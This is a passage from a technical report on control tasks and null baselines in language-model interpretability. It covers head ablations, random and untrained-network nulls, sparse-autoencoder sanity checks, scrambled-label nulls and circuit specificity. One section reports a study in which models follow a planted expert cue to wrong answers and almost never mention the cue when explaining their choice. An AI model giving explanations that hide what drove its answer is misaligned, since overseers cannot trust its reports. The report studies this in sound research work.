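Answer length alone can create a gap. In another invented case, an answer counts as correct only if every token is right, and a general disturbance lowers accuracy on each token from 99% to 97%. Accuracy on one-token answers falls by 2 points. If token errors are independent, accuracy on 50-token answers falls by 39 points, from about 61% to 22%.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of heads responsible for abilities such as mathematics and programming. Their main mathematics test, GSM8K, requires the model to work through word problems in writing. Their off-target score was the average of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the five heads selected for mathematics lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and the off-target average by 1.0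 point.

They also ablated five random heads in the same model. Scores fell by an average of 6.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and by 0.2 points on MMLU, one of the four off-target benchmarks. The mathematics result is far larger than this gap of nearly 6 points and still holds, but a 6-point gap between these two tests would not have been evidence of specificity. Ablating random heads caused no average loss on a multiple-choice arithmetic test. This suggests that GSM8K is more sensitive because it requires long written answers, not because it tests mathematics, although the results varied too much to be sure.

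The choice of answer type can even make a head that matters for almost every task look specific to one. Ablating one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks, but raised the average score for swearing and rhyming by 0.3 points. A researcher who had tested only mathematics, with swearing and rhyming as the controls, would have concluded that the head was highly specific to mathematics. Bair and colleagues call it a universal head and report that the model often repeated itself without it. They scored swearing by counting profanities in the output, so a damaged model could perhaps keep its score by repeating a few profanities. Averaging the two tasks could also hide a loss on one and a gain on the other.

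In two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced scores to about 25%, the guessing rate, on both MMLU and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The other three general benchmarks were largely unharmed. With only those three as controls, the head would seem specific to hazardous knowledge. The drop on MMLU, which is built much like WMDP but covers ordinary subjects, suggests that the head instead handles multiple-choice knowledge questions, which is how Bair and colleagues interpret it.

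### Five heads in GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured the baselines of both the target task and the off-target control, so we can work out what a researcher would have missed without them. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. In the target task, it had to complete a repeated sequence of four words, for example by giving "table" after "river chair green table. river chair green". The control was a set of generated sums such as "Q: 7+5=", with both numbers between 1 and 20. Each task had 200 examples.

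Huang expected the copying task to leave room for improvement, but the model got 99.5% right. On arithmetic it got 0.0%. Huang therefore scored the ablations by log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It is measured in nats, and a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.72. The average on the copying task was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. On this task, the probability of the correct answer could fall a lot while the model still answered correctly.

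The experiment ran as follows:

1. Split the copying examples into two halves before measuring any head.
2. Ablate each of the 144 heads in turn on one half, and select the five whose ablation costs the most log-probability.
3. Measure the average effect of ablating those five heads, still one at a time, on the other half.
4. Compare this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that replace the selected heads by others from the same layers.
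5. Subtract the selected heads' average effect on arithmetic, and compare the resulting specificity gap with the gaps for the random sets.

Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads. Effects and gaps in the table are in nats.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy, intact model | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Arithmetic accuracy, intact model | 0.0% | 0.0% |
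| Effect of selected heads on copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random heads on copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect of other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Specificity gap, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity gap, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value of the specificity gap | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2, none of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect on copying as the selected heads. But about 77 of them had a specificity gap at least as large, which gives the p-value of 0.078. Huang had also committed in advance to doing one larger run, with 500 examples per task, and reporting it whatever the result. The selected heads again had a larger effect on copying than both kinds of control, but the specificity gap shrank to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274. Huang concluded that the evidence does not support a claim of specificity for GPT-2.

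Subtracting the gap from the copying effect in the first run gives the selected heads' effect on arithmetic, 0.273 nats, which is about two thirds of their effect on copying. Random heads have an effect of about 0.02 nats. The selected heads therefore matter far more than typical heads on both tasks. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where Bair and colleagues also found their universal heads in other models. This is consistent with the selected heads being generally important, although Huang did not test what they compute.

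If Huang had measured specificity by accuracy, the arithmetic control could not have shown a drop, because its baseline was already 0.0%. Any loss on copying would then have counted in full as specificity. This is an inference from the baselines, since Huang tested specificity only in log-probability. A reader who didn't know the arithmetic baseline would have had no reason to distrust the result.

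Huang also found an error in existing code for the ablation. The code zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the results of all its heads, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2, the effects measured with the faulty and corrected versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

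### Log-probability on a task the model cannot do

DistilGPT2 passed the specificity test with a control on which its accuracy was also 0.0%. Whether this result is meaningful depends on what log-probability can measure when accuracy is zero.

Log-probability does restore sensitivity, which rescaling the accuracy scores could not do. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test so easy that about a quarter of examinees answered everything correctly. Those examinees had identical data, so no choice of scale could separate them. Log-probability is a new measurement that distinguishes between answers that accuracy scores the same.

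The score on the arithmetic task, however, probably doesn't measure arithmetic. GPT-2's average of −7.44 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,700. A uniform guess over the possible sums, 2 to 40, would give the correct answer a probability of 1 in 39, or −3.66 nats. Because GPT-2 did much worse than that, changes in its score may mostly reflect the probability it gives to numbers in general, or how common the particular number is in text. *From BERT to LLMs* (2025), a study of Chinese grammar in language models, notes that log-probability is sensitive to word frequency and output length. A drop on Huang's control can therefore reveal a general disturbance. But since GPT-2 hasn't shown any arithmetic ability on this task, the absence of a drop can't show that the heads leave that ability unharmed.

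Log-probability has its own scale problem. In the earlier example, a disturbance lowers every log-odds by 1. If the percentages are the model's probability of the right answer, the target loses 0.36 nats, the control at 99% loses 0.02, and the control at 1% loses 0.99. The easy control still gives a false gap of 0.34 nats in favour of specificity. The hard control now gives a gap of −0.64, as if the damage were specific to the control task. In Huang's study, this kind of disturbance would make real specificity harder to find, because the right answer starts at about 44% on copying and far below 1% on arithmetic.

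Other kinds of damage create a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose the intervention halves every logit, which makes all of the model's predictions less confident. On the target task, the right token starts at 90% and a hundred others start at 0.1% each. The right token's probability falls to 23%, a loss of 1.36 nats. On the control task, a wrong token starts at 90% and the right token is one of the hundred at 0.1%. The right token's probability rises to 0.77%, a gain of 2.04 nats. The specificity gap is 3.4 nats, although the damage was the same on both tasks.

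Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to score the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, because the contributions of different parts of the model roughly add up in logits. The same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But they warn that general damage to the model can also improve this score if the wrong answer starts with a much higher logit. This problem is likely on a control task that the model can't do.

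Comparing the selected heads with random heads corrects for some of this, since both are tested on the same two tasks and scored on the same scale. But Huang's random heads barely disturbed the model, so they don't show how a general disturbance as strong as that of the selected heads would affect the two scores. Luo, Liang and Xuan's *SteerCheck* (2026) addresses a similar problem in steering by comparing directions that change the model's output on unrelated prompts equally. The selected heads failed Huang's specificity test on GPT-2, which does not prove that they are general. They passed on DistilGPT2, but this shows only that they matter more for copying than for predicting a number the model cannot calculate.

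### What a baseline record contains

Interpretability researchers have no agreed format for recording a control task's baseline. Based on the cases above, this report proposes recording the score without any intervention, how much it varies across prompts, and how it changes under unrelated interventions.

The unmodified score has to come from the same model, prompt format and scoring method as the experiment, and it means little without the guessing rate. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) recorded the accuracy of 18 models on each of its tasks. Models with more than 7 billion parameters solved all the tasks robustly, while GPT-2 small could solve only simple ones, so a control with a good baseline in one model may score no better than guessing in another. The baseline also needs to include the number of questions. Huang's confidence interval for arithmetic runs from 0.0% to 0.0% because the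 method resamples the observed answers, which were all wrong. Two hundred failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5%.

The spread over prompts includes both differences between questions and the effect of rewording the same question. Differences between questions can make two tasks with the same 75% average react very differently. If harmless rewording moves the intact model's score by 8 points, we can conclude little from a 5-point drop on the control task. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, reports both the average effect of steering and how much it varies across inputs. It also uses multiple-choice questions for both the target behaviour and general abilities, which removes one difference in answer type.

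Testing unrelated interventions shows how much the score changes for reasons other than the claimed mechanism, and the change can be surprisingly large. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from a class of "social" story events. Steering in a random direction lowered the share of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated groups of heads involved in copying. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets of heads from the same layers removed 97.1% of the model's gain from repeated text.

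A stable score under random interventions is reassuring only if the interventions changed the output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a random direction from a model and counted how often a certain behaviour appeared in 50 responses. The count was 19 with the intervention and 21 without it, and in a second set of 50 it was 23 in both conditions. But the wording changed in 42 of the first 50 responses and 44 of the second. The record should include how much the output changed as well as the score, and a positive control would show that the score can fall.

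Researchers can collect all of this before they intervene on the heads they want to make a claim about. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory studies, recommends piloting tests and adjusting their difficulty so that patients don't score at the floor and healthy people at the ceiling. For GPT-2, this would have meant trying easier sums, or replacing arithmetic with another task, until the intact model did about as well on the control as on copying. Researchers should use the intact model's scores to choose which version to keep, since choosing the version that the ablation harms least would reintroduce the bias.

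## Untrained networks, random components and scrambled labels as controls

A researcher who writes an off-target task decides almost everything about it. She has less to decide if a procedure generates the control, for example by drawing heads at random or scrambling labels. But she still chooses the procedure, and some procedures produce controls that almost any result would beat. The main options, roughly from least to most strict, are:

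1. **Random parts.** Ablate heads drawn from anywhere in the model, or add a random direction.
2. **Matched random parts.** Draw the heads from the same layers as the originals, or choose heads that are similarly active.
3. **Untrained or partly random models.** Run the same method on a network with random weights, or freeze some of the weights at random values.
4. **Scrambled identity.** Keep the trained model and the whole fitting procedure, but scramble the values of the variable that the claim is about.

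Controls further down the list usually keep more of the original experiment the same, so a result that beats them has fewer rival explanations. The order is rough because it depends on the method. For example, an untrained network is a strong control for probing, because a probe can do well on it, but a weak one for ablation, because a network that can't do the task has no performance to lose.

### Random heads, drawn once or many times

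Vision-language models answer questions about images. Some researchers look for the attention heads that find the relevant part of an image by ranking heads according to how much attention they pay to it. They then intervene on the top heads to show that the model uses them. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in 12 different ways. They took the top 100 heads each time and ran two tests on 400 questions:

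- **Steering** forces the 100 heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. The score is the probability of the right answer when they attend to the right picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.
- **Masking** stops the 100 heads from attending to the image at all. The score is the resulting drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop when the image has nothing to do with the question.

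They compared each set with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. None of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than its random counterparts. One set scored 0.148 on steering, compared with an average of 0.147 for its counterparts, and 0.126 on masking, compared with an average of −0.001. These heads seem to matter for seeing the image, but steering could not have shown this, since random heads steer the model just as well.

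The steering scores of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a researcher who compares a discovered set with only one random set could find almost any discovered set impressive or worthless. Kadir and Sonntag report that two earlier studies of such heads each relied on a single draw. Relying on a single draw also leaves room for bias, because a researcher who dislikes the first result can draw again without readers being able to tell.

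Matching the layers doesn't always make the control harder to beat. Another of the 12 sets of discovered heads scored 0.102 on steering, close to the average for random sets from the same layers (0.084) but well below the average for random sets from any layer (0.331).

The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the discovered set, the p-value is

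$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 settings, and their correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, which would give 0.57, so no result could have been significant. For two settings they therefore drew 250 random sets, which lowers the minimum to 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction. Both discovered sets beat all 250 on masking, by 17 to 19 standard deviations.

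Random heads from the right layers could still be a weak control if most of them attend very little to the image, so Kadir and Sonntag also matched random heads on how strongly they attend to it. The masking effects remained. Head sets they assembled to cause general damage scored at most 0.025.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

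*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment on a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. As with the salmon, the correlations came from a search that was not corrected for multiple comparisons, and according to the paper, they should disappear after correction. The paper also cites earlier studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods produced plausible explanations of random networks.

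The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on many random networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Give the network new random weights, apply the method again from the beginning, and record the new score.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and compute the p-value with the formula above, counting the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

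*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on trained models with probes on random networks in three tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. In the third task, probes on Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks in this task kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect prediction. This fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

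A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because random layers preserve the identity of each word. The comparison measures what training added to whichever parts of the network the researcher randomizes. If the embeddings are kept, it measures what the later layers contribute. The paper also suggests randomizing only one block of the network, or using a partly trained copy.

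The paper's broader proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation she will consider, and how she measures errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, q(e)\big)\big],$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set, such as "what would the output be if this head were switched off?", and $D$ is the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer. Since she can only test a sample of questions and inputs, she should report uncertainty as well as the best explanation, and compare its score with what random networks achieve.

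An explanation can beat random networks without being the only good one, because a comparison with an untrained network doesn't test for a second pathway. The paper gives the example of a tiny network with an input $X$ of 0 or 1. Two parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Keeping either part alone reproduces the output perfectly. A researcher who found $A$ could truthfully report a perfect score and still be wrong to say that the network relies on $A$ alone. She would discover the mistake by forcing $B$ to 1, because the output would then be 1 whatever the input was.

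### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $d_j$ are the directions, and $b$ is a constant vector. Each number $z_j$ measures how strongly direction $d_j$ is active, and most of these numbers are zero. The encoder computes $z_j$ from $x$, and the decoder stores the directions. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to one concept the model uses, so that they can label or edit it separately.

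Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can tell if an autoencoder has learned such features. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2,304 numbers in each activation vector, and gave them 73,728 features. They compared the fully trained version with three others. One has a decoder frozen at random directions and another has a frozen random encoder. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder can learn, but each direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

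The table gives average scores over three training runs for one autoencoder design, with about 160 features active at a time.

| Version | Variance explained | Classification with one feature | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

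The first score measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The second takes the single feature that best separates examples of a concept from other examples and measures how well it classifies new ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The third tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. In the fourth test, one language model describes what activates a feature, and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. The fully trained version scored 0.90 on the fourth test, and the best frozen version scored 0.87.

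Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The classification scores support this well, since the trained autoencoder scores 0.22 above guessing and the version with random directions scores 0.19 above. A researcher who reported only the trained score would greatly overstate what it shows about the learned directions.

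However, their summary makes the frozen versions look stronger than they are. They write that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, but they take the best frozen version separately for each test. The soft-frozen version is the best of them at editing and the random decoder is the best at classification, but no single version matches the trained autoencoders on every test. Across 30 comparisons per test, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at classification in 21 and at editing in 20. A critic who builds a control also has a claim to defend, and choosing the strongest baseline after seeing the scores favours it.

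The soft-frozen version is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned in training, whereas two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but 0.6 could be enough to pass an editing test. In the version with the random decoder, the directions cannot move during training, though the encoder still learns when each feature should be active.

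Some of the ties may also occur because both the trained and frozen versions score about the same as an edit that does nothing. In a later layer of the same model, the trained autoencoder scored only 0.512 on editing and the frozen ones scored between 0.491 and 0.509. The editing score is the average of success in changing the target fact and success in leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. A tie near that score is therefore little evidence about the quality of either version.

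The strongest evidence for the conclusion comes from a separate test that doesn't depend on frozen baselines, in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

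### Scrambling the identity of the variable

A random direction or an untrained network removes many things at once. A stricter null removes only the link between the activations and the variable that the claim is about. Eftekharizadeh built such nulls to study whether a language model, when explaining its own answer, uses the information that produced it.

This is easier to test if the cause of the answer is known, so the study added the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" before multiple-choice questions, where X was always a wrong option. Over 2,116 questions, the models chose X about 22% of the time without the cue. The cue raised that share by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama 3.2 3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. When then asked why they chose X, the models mentioned the expert in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases, respectively.

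A model could use the cue while writing its explanation without mentioning it, so the study looked at activations. It kept the stated answer fixed at X and compared prompts where the cue named X with prompts where the cue named another wrong option, X′. It then tried three ways of showing that the explanation depends on which option the cue named, each with its own null.

The first method is to patch or ablate components one at a time and check whether a few of them carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation. The control is a random set of components of the same kind from the same layers. The study required the top components to have at least twice the effect of the random ones, and the effect to be at least twice as large as its spread. The ratios were 1.85 and 0.57, so neither requirement was met. The method was able to detect a large effect in an earlier run, which used a different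 cue and measured its effect on the answers instead of the explanations. In that run, 24 of 476 components carried 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as the random set.

**Moving activations between runs.** The second method patches activations from the run in which the model answers into the run in which it explains. This moved the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Activations from any other run might do the same, so the study also patched in activations from a run whose cue named X′, which moved the probabilities by 0.189. The cause was a misalignment of token positions. After the study corrected it, the part of the effect that depended on the cued option was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to +0.022.

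**Recovering a direction.** The third method fits a direction for each pair of options. It models the activation for question $i$ with a cue naming option $c$ as

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic},$$

where $\alpha_i$ depends on the question, $\beta_c$ depends on the cued option and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is the remainder. Subtracting the activations for two cues on the same question cancels $\alpha_i$, so the study could estimate the option effects from many such differences. The direction for changing the cue from X to X′ is $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$, scaled to length one. On questions that the fit had not used, the option effects predicted the differences with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97, so the cued option was easy to recover.

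The study then edited the activations in two ways. Erasing sets the part of the activation along the direction to zero. Replacing gives it the value from the run with the other cue. Two nulls went through the same edits:

- The geometry-matched null is a random direction, drawn so that it tends to point where the activations vary most.
- The scrambled-label null repeats the fit after shuffling the option names separately for each question. If the cue really changed from A to C, the fit might treat it as a change from E to B. The activations stay the same, but the labels no longer say which option the cue named.

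To pass, the real direction's effect had to differ reliably from zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the null's effect to the real direction's effect also had to be below one half. A third condition, that the null's own effect be small, held in every case. The study applied these rules to previously locked test questions and later added a fourth, smaller model under the same rules.

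| Model | Edit | Effect, as a share of really changing the cue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Erasing | 0.00% | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | Replacing | 0.01% | Detectable but negligible, and fails overall |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Erasing | 0.28% | Beats the geometry-matched null, fails against scrambled labels |
| Llama 3.2 1B (added later) | Replacing | 0.05% | Passes, but with unequal edits |

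The Llama 3.2 3B results show most clearly why the choice of control matters. The recovered direction had an R² of 0.95 and the largest effect in the study. Directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not require a direction fitted to the correct options. A researcher who used only the geometry-matched direction as a control could have reported that the explanation depends on the cue, because the recovered direction beat it in all three random draws.

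The scrambled-label null may be too strict, however. Its directions are mixtures of the same activation differences that produced the real direction, and those differences consist mostly of information about the cued option. If there were only two options, scrambling could only swap their names on some questions, so the refitted direction would lie mostly along the same line as the real one. Erasing that line has the same effect whichever way the direction points, so the null would reproduce nearly the whole effect even if the model did use the cue. The overlap should be smaller with up to seven options, as in the study, but it may still explain part of the 61 to 76%.

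This resembles the flaw that Li and colleagues found in random-label control tasks, where scrambling the labels left the information in the activations. Eftekharizadeh points out a different mismatch, which is that shuffling each question separately creates three to four times as many distinct option pairs as the real data contain. Eftekharizadeh therefore presents the comparison as a stress test that doesn't completely isolate the cue's identity.

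### The size of the edits

Directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes, so Eftekharizadeh measured the size of the edits in every comparison. Erasing a direction $v$ from an activation $h$ makes an edit of size $|\langle h, v\rangle|$.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the typical edit with scrambled labels was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real edit, so larger edits don't explain why the null did so well. In Qwen3-8B, the null edits for erasing were 1.5 to 3.5 times as large as the real ones, which could have made the nulls look stronger than they should. The null edits for replacing were less than half as large as the real ones in every model.

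That last imbalance follows almost automatically from the method. Replacing changes the activation by the difference between the two cues along the chosen direction. The real direction was fitted to those same differences, so it will usually capture more of them than a null direction.

The imbalance matters most for Llama 3.2 1B, the only model that passed. Replacing along the real direction had an effect of 0.00047 (confidence interval 0.00020 to 0.00075), which exceeded the effects of both nulls in every draw. The scrambled-label null had 16 to 23% of the real effect, but its edits were only 36 to 39% as large as those along the real direction. The geometry-matched null's edits were about 8% as large.

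A rough calculation, assuming that effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, suggests that scrambled-label edits as large as the real ones would have produced about 40 to 65% of the real effect. The limit was 50%, so the result might not have passed. But effects need not grow in proportion. Eftekharizadeh deliberately did not rescale anything after seeing the result, and reports the pass under the original rules together with the imbalance in edit size.

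The pass has another possible explanation. The stated answer was always X, so changing the expert's cue from X to X′ also made the expert disagree with that answer. The model might respond to this disagreement rather than to which option the expert named, and no null in the study distinguishes between these explanations.

### Why a failed control means "not established"

For the other three models, Eftekharizadeh says only that the tests did not establish that the explanations use the cue, and rejects the conclusion that they don't use it. Each test covered one kind of edit, at one place in the model, with one measure of the outcome.

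The test of the recovered direction edited the activation at only one token, the last one before the answer, in the second or third layer. The sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, so later layers could get the cue from it. The study had chosen the layer where the cued option was easiest to recover. That layer tends to be early and close to the original words, and it may not be where the model uses the information. The model might also encode the cue in a way that no single direction captures.

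The written explanations were also inconclusive. In one set of 2,010 comparisons on Llama 3.2 3B, 1,987 showed no change because the edits were too small to alter the most likely next word. A much larger edit did change the text, so the procedure worked, but the small edits may still have been too weak to reveal a real dependence.

A claim that fails its control therefore loses its support, though it may still be true. Passing the control rules out one rival explanation, but another may still account for the result, as the unequal edits in Llama 3.2 1B show.

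### Repeating the search

A null that matches the claimed result in layer, edit size and fitting procedure can still be too easy to beat if the researcher searched harder for the result than for the null.

Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 neurons to find the one that best tracks a certain concept. None of them has any real connection with the concept, and their scores vary by chance in a normal distribution. The best of the 10,000 will typically score about 3.8 standard deviations above the average. She then scores 100 random directions as controls, and the best of these is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Her neuron beats all 100 controls only because it was picked from 100 times as many candidates. If she drew 10,000 random directions and kept the best, the advantage would disappear.

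The same applies to any pass mark. With 73,728 features and a threshold that a meaningless feature passes 5% of the time, we should expect about 3,700 features to pass by chance. To correct for this, the researcher can compare the best real score with the best score from each repetition of the search:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_j T_j^{(b)} \ge \max_j T_j\}}{B+1}$$

$T_j$ is the real score of candidate $j$, $T_j^{(b)}$ is the score of candidate $j$ in repetition $b$ of the null, and $B$ is the number of repetitions.

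Frozen autoencoders are a good example of a control that repeats the whole method. They have as many features as the trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues selected the best feature in the same way for both. They suspect that some of the high classification scores come from having tens of thousands of features to choose from. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also repeats the whole method on each random network. Eftekharizadeh's study repeated the fit with scrambled labels but kept the layer chosen using the correctly labelled data. This would be a bigger problem if the layer had been chosen for having the largest effect, but a complete repetition would still select the layer separately for each scrambled version.

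Testing the selected components on new data, as Huang did with the heads of GPT-2, removes the share of their advantage that comes from luck. Eftekharizadeh shows how large that share can be. Erasing the direction in Llama 3.2 1B had an effect of +0.0018 on the questions used for final design choices, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

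Heads selected for their effect on copying may matter for many tasks, as Huang's seemed to. If they do, random heads are too weak a control, even on new data. A researcher could instead run the same search on an unrelated task and measure how much ablating the top heads from that search harms copying. Those heads would also tend to be generally important, so the comparison would be fairer.

A null can only repeat the steps that the researcher counts as part of the search. If she tried four layers, three sets of prompts and two ways of fitting the direction, she made up to 24 attempts, and a null that repeats only the last one is too narrow. Other researchers can't build a null that matches the search without a record of these attempts. Eftekharizadeh reports the abandoned methods as well as the final one, including an early version that used one direction for all the options and failed before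 any edit.

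## Using tasks from other sources as controls

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether circuits are specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani ran the same circuit search on six tasks in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, then compared each task's circuit with those of the other five. They took most of the tasks from other researchers, who had not written them to make these circuits look specific. For many circuits, removing the circuit damaged performance on its own task far more than removing random parts of the model did, but hardly more than removing the circuits of other tasks.

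### Swapping circuits between tasks

The procedure had four steps:

1. Take 1,000 examples of a task. For each one, estimate how much every part of the model contributes to the right answer, and keep the top 10% of parts.
2. Define the task's circuit as the parts that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples.
3. Set the circuit's activations to zero and measure how far accuracy falls on 200 new examples of the task.
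4. Do the same with the circuits of the other five tasks, one at a time, still measuring accuracy on the first task.

Li and Subramani used two estimation methods in step 1, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching). Both approximate the results of activation patching for all parts at once, but they calculate the model's gradients differently. Li and Subramani also ran the procedure at both the component level, where the parts are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and the neuron level, where the parts are individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

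If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit of task $B$, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

This design compares the effects of ablating different circuits on the same task, whereas Huang compared the effects of the same ablation on two tasks. Accuracy on task $A$ starts from the same baseline whichever circuit the researcher ablates, so an off-target task that is too easy or too hard can't create a false gap. But the circuits may differ in size, and ablating a larger one may do more damage to performance on every task.

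The table gives medians for the first row and averages over models and tasks for the other two.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage compared with random parts, as a share of the intact model's accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
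| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits found by EAP-IG are consistent across examples, and removing them does far more damage than removing random components. They would therefore pass the usual tests, but their specificity gap is close to zero. The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP.

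The component circuits aren't specific because they consist largely of the same parts. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in either. For EAP-IG, the average overlap between the circuits of two different tasks was 0.56. The overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task was 0.23, so changing the discovery method altered a circuit more than changing the task did.

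In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit found by EAP-IG includes all 28 MLP blocks, and in Gemma 2 2B it includes about 24 of 26. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin a model's performance on any task, which could hide smaller specialized components. Circuits this large also leave too few MLP blocks outside them to build random sets with the same mix of components, as was intended. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit became specific in most models. Their results are therefore strong evidence that these large circuits aren't specific, but weaker evidence that the models have no specialized components.

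Neuron circuits are much more specific, but they leave out most of what the model uses on any one example. They also vary greatly in size, from about 170 to about 6,900 neurons in Gemma 2 2B. The largest is for a task about colours, and its gap could partly reflect its size. Size can't explain the gap for the smallest, which is for a set of hard science questions. Ablating its neurons reduced accuracy on those questions by more than half, while ablating the other tasks' circuits, all of them larger, reduced it by less than a third on average.

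### Where the six tasks came from

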